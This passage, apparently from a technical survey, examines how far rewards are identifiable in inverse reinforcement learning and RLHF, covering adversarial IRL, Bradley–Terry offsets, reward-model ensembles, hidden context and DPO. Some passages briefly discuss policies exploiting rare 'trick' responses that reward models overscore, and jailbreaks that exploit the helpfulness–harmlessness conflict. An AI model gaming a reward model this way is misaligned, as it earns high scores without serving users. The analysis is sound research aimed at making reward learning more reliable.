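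Neither number depends on how many states there are, so the guarantee extends beyond tabular environments, but it covers checking a reward, not finding the right one. Lazzati and colleagues did not test the algorithm experimentally, and they describe the assumptions of linear MDPs as too strong for many real applications.

For token-level text generation, it is a strong assumption that transitions are linear in a small number of features. Each choice of token leads to a different text, so a linear description of the transitions needs at least as many features as there are possible texts at that position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible texts after only two tokens.

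The response-level version avoids this problem because it has no transitions to describe. Only the reward has to be linear in the features, as it is when engineers freeze a language model and train just the final layer of the reward model. Exploration is also unnecessary. But J*(r) is the score of the best response to each prompt, and nobody can search all the possible responses. Using the best of a few samples would underestimate J*(r) and make a reward look more compatible than it is, because the samples may well miss a rare trick that gets a high score from the reward model.

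### Adversarial IRL and rewards that transfer

Neural networks can learn their own features. Adversarial IRL, a method from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trains a policy network together with a discriminator, which estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the policy:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here f is the output of a neural network. The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s) and is higher for steps that look like the expert's. If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which is the action's advantage under the maximum-entropy model.

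An advantage is a bad reward to transfer, because it records which actions were good in the old environment. In the thermostat example, it favours "on", and an agent trained on it would keep choosing "on" after the electrician swaps the wires. Fu and colleagues therefore build f from two networks, a reward g that depends only on the current state and a potential h that absorbs any shaping:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

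If a person chooses "on" 73 per cent of the time in both states, the method fits a g and an h that are both 1.11 higher in the warm state, which implies that the person likes warmth. If the person does like warmth, an agent trained on g will correctly choose "off" after the rewiring.

But the method gives the same answer if the person likes using the switch itself, because g cannot represent a reward for an action. In that case, the agent will do the opposite of what the person wants after the rewiring. Restricting the reward to the current state also removes the redistribution problem that Skalse and Abate describe, but this only helps if the person's reward does depend only on the current state.

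Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant under the following conditions:

- The expert follows the maximum-entropy model, and training reaches its optimum.
- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- The environment is "decomposable", which roughly means that its transitions link all the states closely enough to separate a function of the current state from a function of the next one.

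The earlier maze, where every move takes a mouse to the other side, is not decomposable. With γ at 0.9, we can add 9 to every reward on the left and subtract 10 from every reward on the right. A move from left to right and back then changes the return by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the mouse behaves as before. But in a new maze where the mouse can stand still, it might stay on the left forever if trained on the altered reward.

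Token-level text generation is not decomposable either, because each partial response has only one possible predecessor. As before, this is harmless as long as only a response's total reward matters.

### What later work found

Fu and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 16 states and recovered the exact reward. On continuous control tasks, they compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which copies the expert without recovering a reward. The method did about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and much better when it changed.

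In later experiments, learned rewards transferred poorly in some settings. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites three such studies from 2020 to 2022. The theory also has a gap when transitions are random. Cao and colleagues point out that an environment with only one action can be decomposable, even though watching an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward.

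The earlier thermostat example, where the state includes rain, is less extreme. If any combination of room temperature and weather can follow any other, the environment is decomposable, and the person's reward may depend only on the state. Even then, the person's behaviour doesn't reveal the reward for rain, which matters if the agent can influence the weather in a later environment.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces decomposability with a rank condition. The matrix of transition probabilities under the optimal policy, minus the identity matrix, must have rank one less than the number of states. Zhang and colleagues show that large random environments almost always meet this condition. They attribute poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithms used in training, not to adversarial IRL itself. They report much better transfer when they use PPO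 to learn the reward in the original environment and SAC to train the policy in the new one.

The rank condition does not guarantee that the reward is right, although better training may well have helped. The rainy thermostat also meets the condition. If the optimal policy always keeps the heater on, the room stays warm and only the weather varies, which gives the matrix the required rank. Yet no training algorithm can determine the reward for rain.

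The earlier results on learning from two environments also use a rank condition, which identifies the reward when the learner knows each expert's behaviour exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example that meets this condition, but in which the experts are only approximately optimal under the learned reward. That reward can perform very poorly in a new environment. Neural networks always leave some error of this kind, so the condition is not enough for them.

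### Recovering a language model's reward

With language models, the "expert" can itself be a trained model, and the aim can be to find out what its training rewarded. An auditor can query such an expert on any prompt, but the lower bound on expert samples holds even with that access. The model might still behave differently on one prompt in a million.

Joselowitz and colleagues tried to recover their known toxicity reward by comparing non-toxic outputs from after the training with toxic outputs from before it. The recovered reward was a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so it was linear in learned features. They trained this layer to score the non-toxic text above the toxic text, penalising mistakes more heavily than they rewarded successes.

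For the larger experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues used 1,500 sentences for training and 500 for testing. Half the sentences in each set were toxic. The reward recovered from the 70-million-parameter model classified 84.2 per cent of the test sentences correctly, compared with 88.5 per cent for the 410-million-parameter model. They then used the recovered rewards to train new models. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

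| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the original for both models. The smaller model's result is more informative because the original reward barely changed the larger model. When the original training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the 70-million-parameter model was right only about half the time, and training on it made that model more toxic than before (16.5 per cent).

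This is limited evidence that the method would work for auditing, because the researchers sorted the examples by toxicity and so gave the learner labels for the property it was supposed to discover. A classifier trained on those labels could do well even if the original reward had also favoured something else, such as short answers. When a model's training reward is unknown, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that capture the property of interest, but the auditor must then guess what that property is.

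They also found signs that the reward was not identifiable. They saved a version of the learned reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight versions had similar F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy), all above 0.80, but scored the same kinds of text very differently. Some mostly penalised toxic sentences, while others mostly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength, since the versions might reflect different human preferences. But there was only one original reward, so the variety cannot come from differences between people. Some of it may be harmless scaling or a constant offset, although scale would matter in training with a KL penalty.

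Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers can also be interpreted as IRL. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, at the token level and without discounting, the fine-tuning objective is equivalent to that of an existing IRL method, so the fine-tuned model implicitly contains a reward for every token. As in the earlier maximum-entropy results, if demonstrators write one answer to a prompt more often than another, the more common answer gets a higher total reward, which is wrong if it is more common only because it is easier to write.

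### Imperfect demonstrators and readable rewards

One response to this problem is to stop treating common behaviour as good behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume instead that the learner is given an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. The learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set. They prove that, in a finite environment, sufficiently varied demonstrators can narrow the set to rewards under which the policy that is optimal for the true reward is also optimal, or nearly so, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. The proof requires the limits to be correct. If they are too strict, they can exclude the true reward, just as a bad choice of features can.

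The same idea worked in a tabular setting and, less completely, in a language model. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method favoured the mistakes most demonstrators shared.

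The language model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each demonstrator could use one of five tools correctly and made dummy calls to the rest. The learned model scored a correct response above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum-entropy method and 50 per cent for a reward that scores everything equally. With demonstrators for all five tools, the figure was 75 per cent. The theorems do not rule out the remaining errors, because the neural version turns the strict limits into penalties and checks the planning constraints only on the available data.

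*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) restricts the reward differently, by having a language model write it as computer code. An evolutionary search revises the code to fit expert trajectories. Policies trained on the resulting rewards performed well on simulated robots, simple grid worlds and Android phone tasks. The demonstrations are still ambiguous, since a program that rewards the thermostat's switch and one that rewards the room's warmth would both fit them. But an engineer can read the program and see which one it rewards, which is much harder to do from a neural network's weights.

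## What comparisons of text reveal about a neural reward model

The earlier results on comparisons assumed a judge who could compare any two trajectories as often as needed. People who compare text for a reward model usually see two responses to the same prompt, which leaves part of the reward undetermined even with unlimited data. Most responses also appear in only one comparison, so most of what the reward model computes comes from how the network generalises.

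### The prompt-dependent offset

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding an offset f(x) to the score of every response to prompt x changes none of the probabilities. This offset is the only ambiguity that remains after unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses to a prompt. A learner with those comparisons would know each preference probability p and could calculate each gap as log(p / (1 − p)). The gaps fix all the scores for that prompt once we choose one of them. Suppose two answers to a cooking question have true scores of 3 and 2, and two answers to a tax question have true scores of −1 and −3. A reward model that gives 0 and −1 to the cooking answers, and 12 and 10 to the tax answers, fits the comparisons perfectly because the gaps are still 1 and 2.

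Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat rewards that differ by such an offset as equivalent and prove that they also have the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. In the exact solution, the offset multiplies the weight of every response to x by exp(f(x)/β), and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 removes this factor. Their training method, DPO, uses this equivalence to choose a convenient offset.

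In the token-level version, the offset is a case of potential shaping with γ = 1. We give the prompt the potential Φ(x) = −f(x) and every finished response the potential 0. The shaping terms then add up to

Φ(end) − Φ(x) = 0 − (−f(x)) = f(x)

The potentials of partial responses cancel when the token rewards are added up, so they can have any values. Suppose a three-token response has a score of 2, all of it at the last token. If the potential is 0 for the prompt, 1 after the first token, 5 after the second and 0 after the last, the token rewards change from 0, 0 and 2 to 1, 4 and −3, which still add up to 2. Any two token-level rewards that fit the same comparisons differ by such a potential, namely the difference between their running totals minus f(x). So if engineers train a reward model on comparisons of whole responses and then use it to score partial ones, the comparisons do not determine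 the partial scores.

The earlier result for whole trajectories allowed only potentials with the same value in every starting state, because the judge could compare trajectories that started in different states. When the judge compares only responses to the same prompt, the potential can differ between prompts.

### Where the offset matters

Whether the offset does any harm depends on what engineers do with the scores.

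| Use of the score | Does the offset matter? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | No |
| Finding the optimal policy under a KL penalty | No |
| Blocking every response that scores below 0 | Yes |
| Finding the prompts that a language model handles worst | Yes |
| Taking the lowest or median score from several reward models | Yes |

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models into an ensemble so that the errors of one matter less. Suppose an ensemble gives each response the lower of two models' scores. One model scores two responses 3 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. If we add 10 to both of the first model's scores, the lower score always comes from the second model, so the second response wins. If we add 10 to the second model's scores instead, the first response wins. The models fit the comparison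 data equally well in both cases. Averaging the scores avoids this problem because an offset raises both responses' averages equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues removed the ambiguity by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))², which pulls the average score of each compared pair towards zero. This makes minimums and medians usable, but the offset it sets is only a convention. The penalty pulls the average towards zero whether both answers in a pair are excellent or terrible, so a threshold at 0 still doesn't separate good answers from bad ones.

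Learning the true offset requires different data. Ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, don't have this ambiguity, and neither do comparisons between responses to different prompts. If people compared the better cooking answer with the better tax answer, the learner could work out the gap of 4 between them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for such comparisons for another reason. The gaps tend to be larger, so fewer labels are wrong. For example, if the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a Bradley–Terry judge picks the better of two random responses to the same prompt about 73 per cent of the time. If the prompts' averages also vary with standard deviation 1, the figure for responses to different prompts is about 78 per cent.

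Part of that gain comes from differences between prompts, which don't help rank answers to a single prompt. But cross-prompt comparisons also train the network's shared parameters, which was useful in Sun and colleagues' experiments. When both responses to a prompt were of middling quality, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons did much better. Cross-prompt comparisons were less needed when the pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses. Randomly chosen pairs had quality gaps similar to those of the middling pairs. However, another reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiments didn't test whether people can sensibly compare responses to unrelated prompts.

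### Responses that nobody compares

Suppose people compare response a only with b, and c only with d, where all four answer the same prompt. We can't learn how a's score compares with c's, however many times people repeat these comparisons, because adding 100 to the scores of both a and b changes neither preference probability. If we draw each response as a point and each comparison as a line, the data determine a table of scores, up to an added constant, only when the lines connect all the points.

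Preference data for language models are much sparser than this. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public leaderboard on which people compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. Reward-model data often contain only N/2 comparisons for N responses, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to N log N.

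A table with a separate score for each response would be useless with so little data. The training loss for a pair keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's, so a single comparison is fitted best by an infinite gap between the two scores. The table would also have no entry for a new response. OpenAI had people rank K responses to a prompt for InstructGPT, but such a ranking compares those K responses only with one another.

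A reward model can still compare a with c, because it represents all responses using the same features. Suppose a contains three correct facts, b contains two, and both are curt. Both c and d contain two correct facts, but c is polite and d is curt. If people prefer a to b 73 per cent of the time and c to d 88 per cent of the time, a reward that is linear in these features gives each fact a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 2, so it scores c 1 point higher than a.

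This prediction treats b and d as equally good because they have the same features. If d also contains dangerous advice that the features leave out, the true gap between a and c could be anything. The comparisons would be the same, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake. Good features can link the pairs, but the justification for using them has to come from something other than the comparisons.

### The linear guarantee and coverage

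When the features are fixed and the true reward really is linear in them, there is a proof that learning from a finite sample works. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the reward r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features and θ the unknown weights. The learner chooses the weights that make the observed choices most probable, which is called maximum likelihood and is the same as minimising the usual training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error in the predicted gaps, over the pairs that people compared, is at most

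C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest gap that the learner considers possible. This slope is about 0.1 for a gap of 2 but only 0.00005 for a gap of 10, because people choose the better response nearly every time when the gap is that large. Their choices then reveal little about its exact size.

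The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, which is an improvement on the tabular case, but it is too weak to be useful for a large model. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 features, so with 33,000 comparisons √(d/n) is 0.35. If no gap exceeds 2 and C is 1, dividing by γ gives an error of up to 3.4, which is larger than any true gap.

This bound covers only the kinds of pairs in the data. To bound the loss of a policy, Zhu and colleagues multiply it by a second term, which measures coverage. Let Σ be the average, over all comparisons, of the product of the feature differences with themselves (a d-by-d matrix). The coverage term is

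‖Σ^(−1/2) (E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v)‖

where π* is the best policy and v is any fixed reference point in feature space. The term is small if the comparisons often varied the features that distinguish the best responses from the reference. If the only relevant feature is politeness, and one comparison in 100 is between a polite response and a curt one, Σ is 0.01 and one unit of politeness contributes 1/√0.01 = 10. If no comparison varies politeness, the term is infinite. Liu and colleagues make the same point about the weights, since comparisons can identify only those that affect a gap between compared responses.

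### Why pessimism can help

The guarantee for policies doesn't apply to maximum likelihood. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four responses and two relevant features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

People compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. B is worse than C but has a 27 per cent chance of winning that one comparison. If B wins and n is large, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring option chooses A or B and loses at least 1. More comparisons of A with B cannot correct this, because both have the same first feature. The average loss therefore never falls below 0.1, however large n becomes.

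A pessimistic learner keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, and judges each policy by the weights that give it the lowest reward. One comparison leaves the first feature's weight very uncertain, so A and B could be very bad. The many comparisons of A with B give a good estimate of the second feature's weight, so the learner can tell that D is slightly better than C. It chooses D even though nobody compared D with anything, because coverage depends on features rather than individual responses. If n is too small to establish that the second feature is good, the learner may choose C, but C's reward is only 0.1 lower.

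Pessimism leads to worse choices when good responses are poorly covered. If the first feature's true weight were 1, A would be the best response, and a pessimistic learner would still avoid it. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the coverage term for A is large in that case.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect. The penalty can have this effect only if the comparisons cover the responses that the reference policy produces. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that people generally compare responses from another source. Even when the sources match, two equally rare responses get the same penalty if the reward model scores only one of them accurately.

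### Guarantees for neural networks

The proof for linear rewards relies on the training loss curving upwards in every direction that the data cover. A neural network's loss may not do this. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has an extra term that doesn't shrink with more data. The term is proportional to how sharply the reward bends as the parameters change, and they leave removing it as an open problem. With unlimited data, the true parameters minimise the loss, but other parameters may too.

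Sun and colleagues prove a result in which the error does go to zero. They consider a network that takes a fixed embedding, a list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and computes a score. Their theorem requires the following:

- The true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, so the embedding contains everything that matters.
- The network's weights are bounded, many of them are zero, and its size grows suitably with the data.
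- Training comes close to the lowest possible loss.
- People rarely compare responses of very different quality.

The error in the predicted preference probabilities then shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to

n^(−(1+α)s / ((1+α)s + d))

where s measures how smooth the reward is and α, between 0 and 1, how rare the lopsided comparisons are. Suppose s is 2 and α is 1. With a 4-number embedding the exponent is −1/2, so halving the error takes four times as much data. With 4,096 numbers the exponent is −4/4,100, and halving the error takes 2^1,025 times as much data, or about 10^308. The theorem shows that the standard method is heading for the right answer, but this rate cannot explain why reward models work after tens of thousands of comparisons. One possible explanation, which Zhu and colleagues mention in support of pessimism, is that the features of meaningful text lie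 close to a surface with far fewer dimensions.

The theorem's error is also an average over pairs like those in the training data, so the theorem allows large errors on rare responses, such as the trick responses in the earlier text version of Mirage. An optimised policy may produce such responses often. Sun and colleagues conclude that the learned reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant. But if people compare only responses to the same prompt, and the prompt can be identified from the embedding, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

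In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (January 2026) show that enough prompts identify the true weights exactly if the features vary in every direction. They consider this condition unrealistic because features in high-dimensional models rarely vary that way. Without it, exact identification is impossible, but a good policy may not need it, because a weight that affects none of the responses in use can be wrong without consequences. If the part of the feature space that the prompts leave uncovered shrinks as data accumulate, the policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

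In this result, n counts prompts, and the learner sees the true reward of each response. The theorem is therefore about the second stage of RLHF and does not cover errors in a reward model fitted to comparisons. Li and colleagues also assume that the reward is linear and that the features of all the responses to a prompt are linearly independent. Each prompt can therefore have at most d responses, which is only 4,096 in the LLaMA example.

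### Separating causes from correlates

Other researchers try to make the network use the right features. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide a language model's internal summary of a response into two parts, one meant to hold what causes people's preferences and the other meant to hold everything else, such as length or flattery. The reward depends only on the first part. A second network is trained to predict preferences from the second part, and training also changes the summary to make those predictions fail. Further penalties limit how much information the first part holds and require the two parts together to preserve the original summary.

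In their experiments on mathematics and dialogue with 7-billion-parameter models, this improved the reward model's accuracy and made it less sensitive to length and flattery. These results are useful evidence about those datasets, but they don't show that the method can identify causes from comparisons in general, because it assumes that the summary divides in this way and relies only on the preferences.

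Suppose the more accurate answer is also the longer one in every comparison. Length then predicts preferences just as well as accuracy does. The second network could use length to predict preferences, so training pushes length out of the part of the summary meant to hold it. The data fit a reward that depends on accuracy, on length or on both. Separating these possibilities requires comparing a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one, or assuming in advance that length doesn't matter.

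### Reward models that differ only in random seed

If many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, training the same reward model twice should give different results. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

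On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. Those of the largest size averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2 per cent on helpful dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). Two models could still disagree on as many as 57 per cent of the pairs even if each were right 71.4 per cent of the time.

When Eisenstein and colleagues used the models to choose the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three sizes. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 responses could be about equally good. In a more informative test, they took the responses that one model ranked highest and scored them with the other models. Some drop in score is inevitable, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too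 high. But scores dropped more under models with a different pretraining seed than under models with the same one, so models with the same pretraining also share some of their errors. This difference persisted in larger models.

Training a policy on one of the reward models made the disagreement worse. During reinforcement learning on the summaries, the researchers repeatedly sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. The policy was moving towards responses that the comparisons had not covered, where reward models that generalise differently give different scores.

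*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measured how much ten reward models trained on the same data varied in their scores for the same preferred response. It used four categories of a standard benchmark: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The variances ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4 in each category. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a response that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred 88 per cent of the time. Part of this variation could be harmless constant offsets, but a further check showed that they could not explain all of it. Differences in scale, which don't affect the ranking of responses, might account for some of the rest. The results therefore confirm that the scores are poorly determined, but the test by Eisenstein and colleagues is stronger evidence that the models prefer different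 responses.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between reward models can stand in for the uncertainty that a pessimistic learner needs. A single reward model doesn't provide it, because it gives one number for each response, whether the comparisons covered similar responses or not. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ways of combining models are versions of one formula:

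r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average over the models in the ensemble, and β sets how pessimistic the result is. Hahami and colleagues use the same β as for the KL penalty, though the two could differ. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2, and the other two give it −2. The plain average is 1.2. The formula gives 1.06 when β is 10, −0.46 when β is 1 and −1.84 when β is 0.1. The result moves from the plain average towards the lowest score as β falls.

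If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the average minus the variance divided by 2β. This version is popular because it is simple, but it can give a result far below any model's score, such as about −13 in the example with β at 0.1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles because the alternative is sensitive to single low scores. However, with five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 per cent. Offsets would also distort the variance, so engineers should first centre each model's scores for a prompt.

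An ensemble doesn't help when all its models make the same mistake, because their agreement then looks like certainty. The pessimistic learner in the linear theory considers every set of weights consistent with the data, whereas an ensemble contains only the few that training produced. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than those with only different fine-tuning seeds, but that all their models shared some errors.

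### When judges want different things

The discussion so far assumes that a single reward lies behind the comparisons. In practice, engineers combine the choices of many people, who may disagree. This disagreement can act like the noise of a single judge. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly if everyone shares an underlying score for each response and adds a personal bias, as long as the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution.

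But people also disagree for systematic reasons that the data don't record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these reasons hidden context and gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students with low incomes. A reward model trained on everyone's choices therefore gives information about the grants a low score, although some students need that information to afford college.

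Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and value essay tips at 1 and grant information at 0. The other 20 per cent are low-income students who value grant information at 10 and essay tips at 0. On average, grant information is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and essay tips are worth 0.8. If everyone always picks what they prefer, essay tips win 80 per cent of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives them a reward 1.39 higher than grant information. If the low-income students valued grant information at only 2, its average value would be 0.4, and essay tips would be better on average. The comparisons would be identical, though, so no network of any size could distinguish the two cases from such data.

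Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the standard method instead ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average probability that a response beats the others. This is because, at the lowest training loss, the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its opponents, must match the real one. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their real win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a small penalty on large scores, and a reward that can take any form.

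A Borda count can put a response first even when most people prefer another. For example, if 60 per cent of judges rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, the Borda count puts B first, although most judges prefer A.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
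| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although 60 per cent of judges prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, A would have scored highest, even though every judge prefers B to C. With a single Bradley–Terry judge and unlimited data, the choice of pairs wouldn't affect the result as long as the pairs connected all the responses. When judges differ, the engineers' choice of which responses to sample affects the result, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove that effect.

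The exact Borda rule may not hold for a real reward model, because engineers don't choose pairs uniformly and the network shares parameters between responses. With or without these conditions, comparisons lose information about how strongly each group feels.

Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B wins only 40 per cent of its comparisons with C, its score falls from 70 to 40 per cent, and A comes first. A also comes first if only slightly more than a fifth of all judges misreport in this way.

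Engineers could train a reward that depends on the relevant context if they recorded it, but they first have to know what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect that context is missing, by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response. They tried this on an Anthropic dataset in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which instruction each judge had been given. The method detected the conflict between the two aims. Giving lower scores to responses with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with "jailbreaks", prompts that exploit this conflict to obtain harmful help.

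## When the language model cannot represent every policy

Even a perfect reward model helps only if training can use its scores to produce a good policy. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective and the derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO) both assume that the policy can take any form, but a language model has too few parameters to represent every policy.

### The exact solution and what it ignores

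For a given prompt x, define the policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel, and any policy π gets the value

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for all policies. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. If training cannot reach π*, the best available policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*, averaged over prompts.

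Like potential shaping, adding an offset that depends only on the prompt changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal, even when the model can represent only some policies. Rescaling the reward does change the optimal policy. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the reference policy produces them equally often, and β is 1. The optimal policy then gives them probabilities of 24, 67 and 9 per cent. Doubling the rewards changes these to 12, 87 and 2 per cent, as halving β would.

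Other ways of using a reward ignore more of the information in it. Best-of-n selection samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. GRPO normalises the scores within each prompt's group of responses, which removes their offset and scale but preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4, while scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training therefore discourages the response that scored 1 in the first case but not in the second, although best-of-n would choose the third response in both.

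### How DPO turns a policy into a reward

DPO uses the equation for r(x, y) in reverse, treating β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward of any policy π. This is now usually called the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of rewards that differ only by prompt-dependent offsets contains a reward of this form, which we can find by subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class. In the example with scores of 2, 3 and 1, β log Z is 2.31, so the implicit rewards are −0.31, 0.69 and −1.31, with the same gaps as the original scores.

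Each reward class contains only one implicit reward, provided that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. If two policies had implicit rewards that differed by an offset f(x), one policy's probabilities for prompt x would all be exp(f(x)/β) times the other's. Both policies' probabilities for x add up to 1, so f(x) must be 0. Policies and reward classes therefore match one to one.

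For a comparison between a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r, DPO puts the implicit rewards into the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)))

The term β log Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. This makes the method practical, since computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

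If the policy can take any form and there are unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of every pair, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is the same one that RLHF would find with the true reward. When the network can represent only some policies, each of those policies is still optimal for its own implicit reward. But a reward may have an optimal policy that the network cannot represent, and DPO cannot express that reward.

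Recent theory still assumes that this problem does not arise. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study versions of DPO that also use ratings of how much better one response is than the other. Their proofs require the network to be able to represent the optimal policy π* for every reward within a given range, and they note that even the derivation of the DPO loss needs this. A language model would have to be able to adjust the probability of each response to each prompt independently.

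### Three responses and one parameter

The example by Gopalan and colleagues in which DPO makes a policy worse is small enough to work out in full. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)

Training starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely. A positive θ makes the first response more likely than the second, and a negative θ makes it less likely. No value of θ makes the second response more likely than the first while keeping the second and third equally likely.

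The implicit reward of the first response exceeds that of the third by βθ, and the true gap is 1, so with β = 10, matching it requires θ = 0.1. The implicit gap between the first and second responses is 2βθ, but the first should score 1 lower, which requires θ = −0.05. The second should score 2 above the third, which requires θ = −0.2. The θ that DPO fits is a compromise between these values, and the most frequently compared pairs influence it most.

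| Method (β = 10) | θ | Probabilities of the three responses | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 2.000 |
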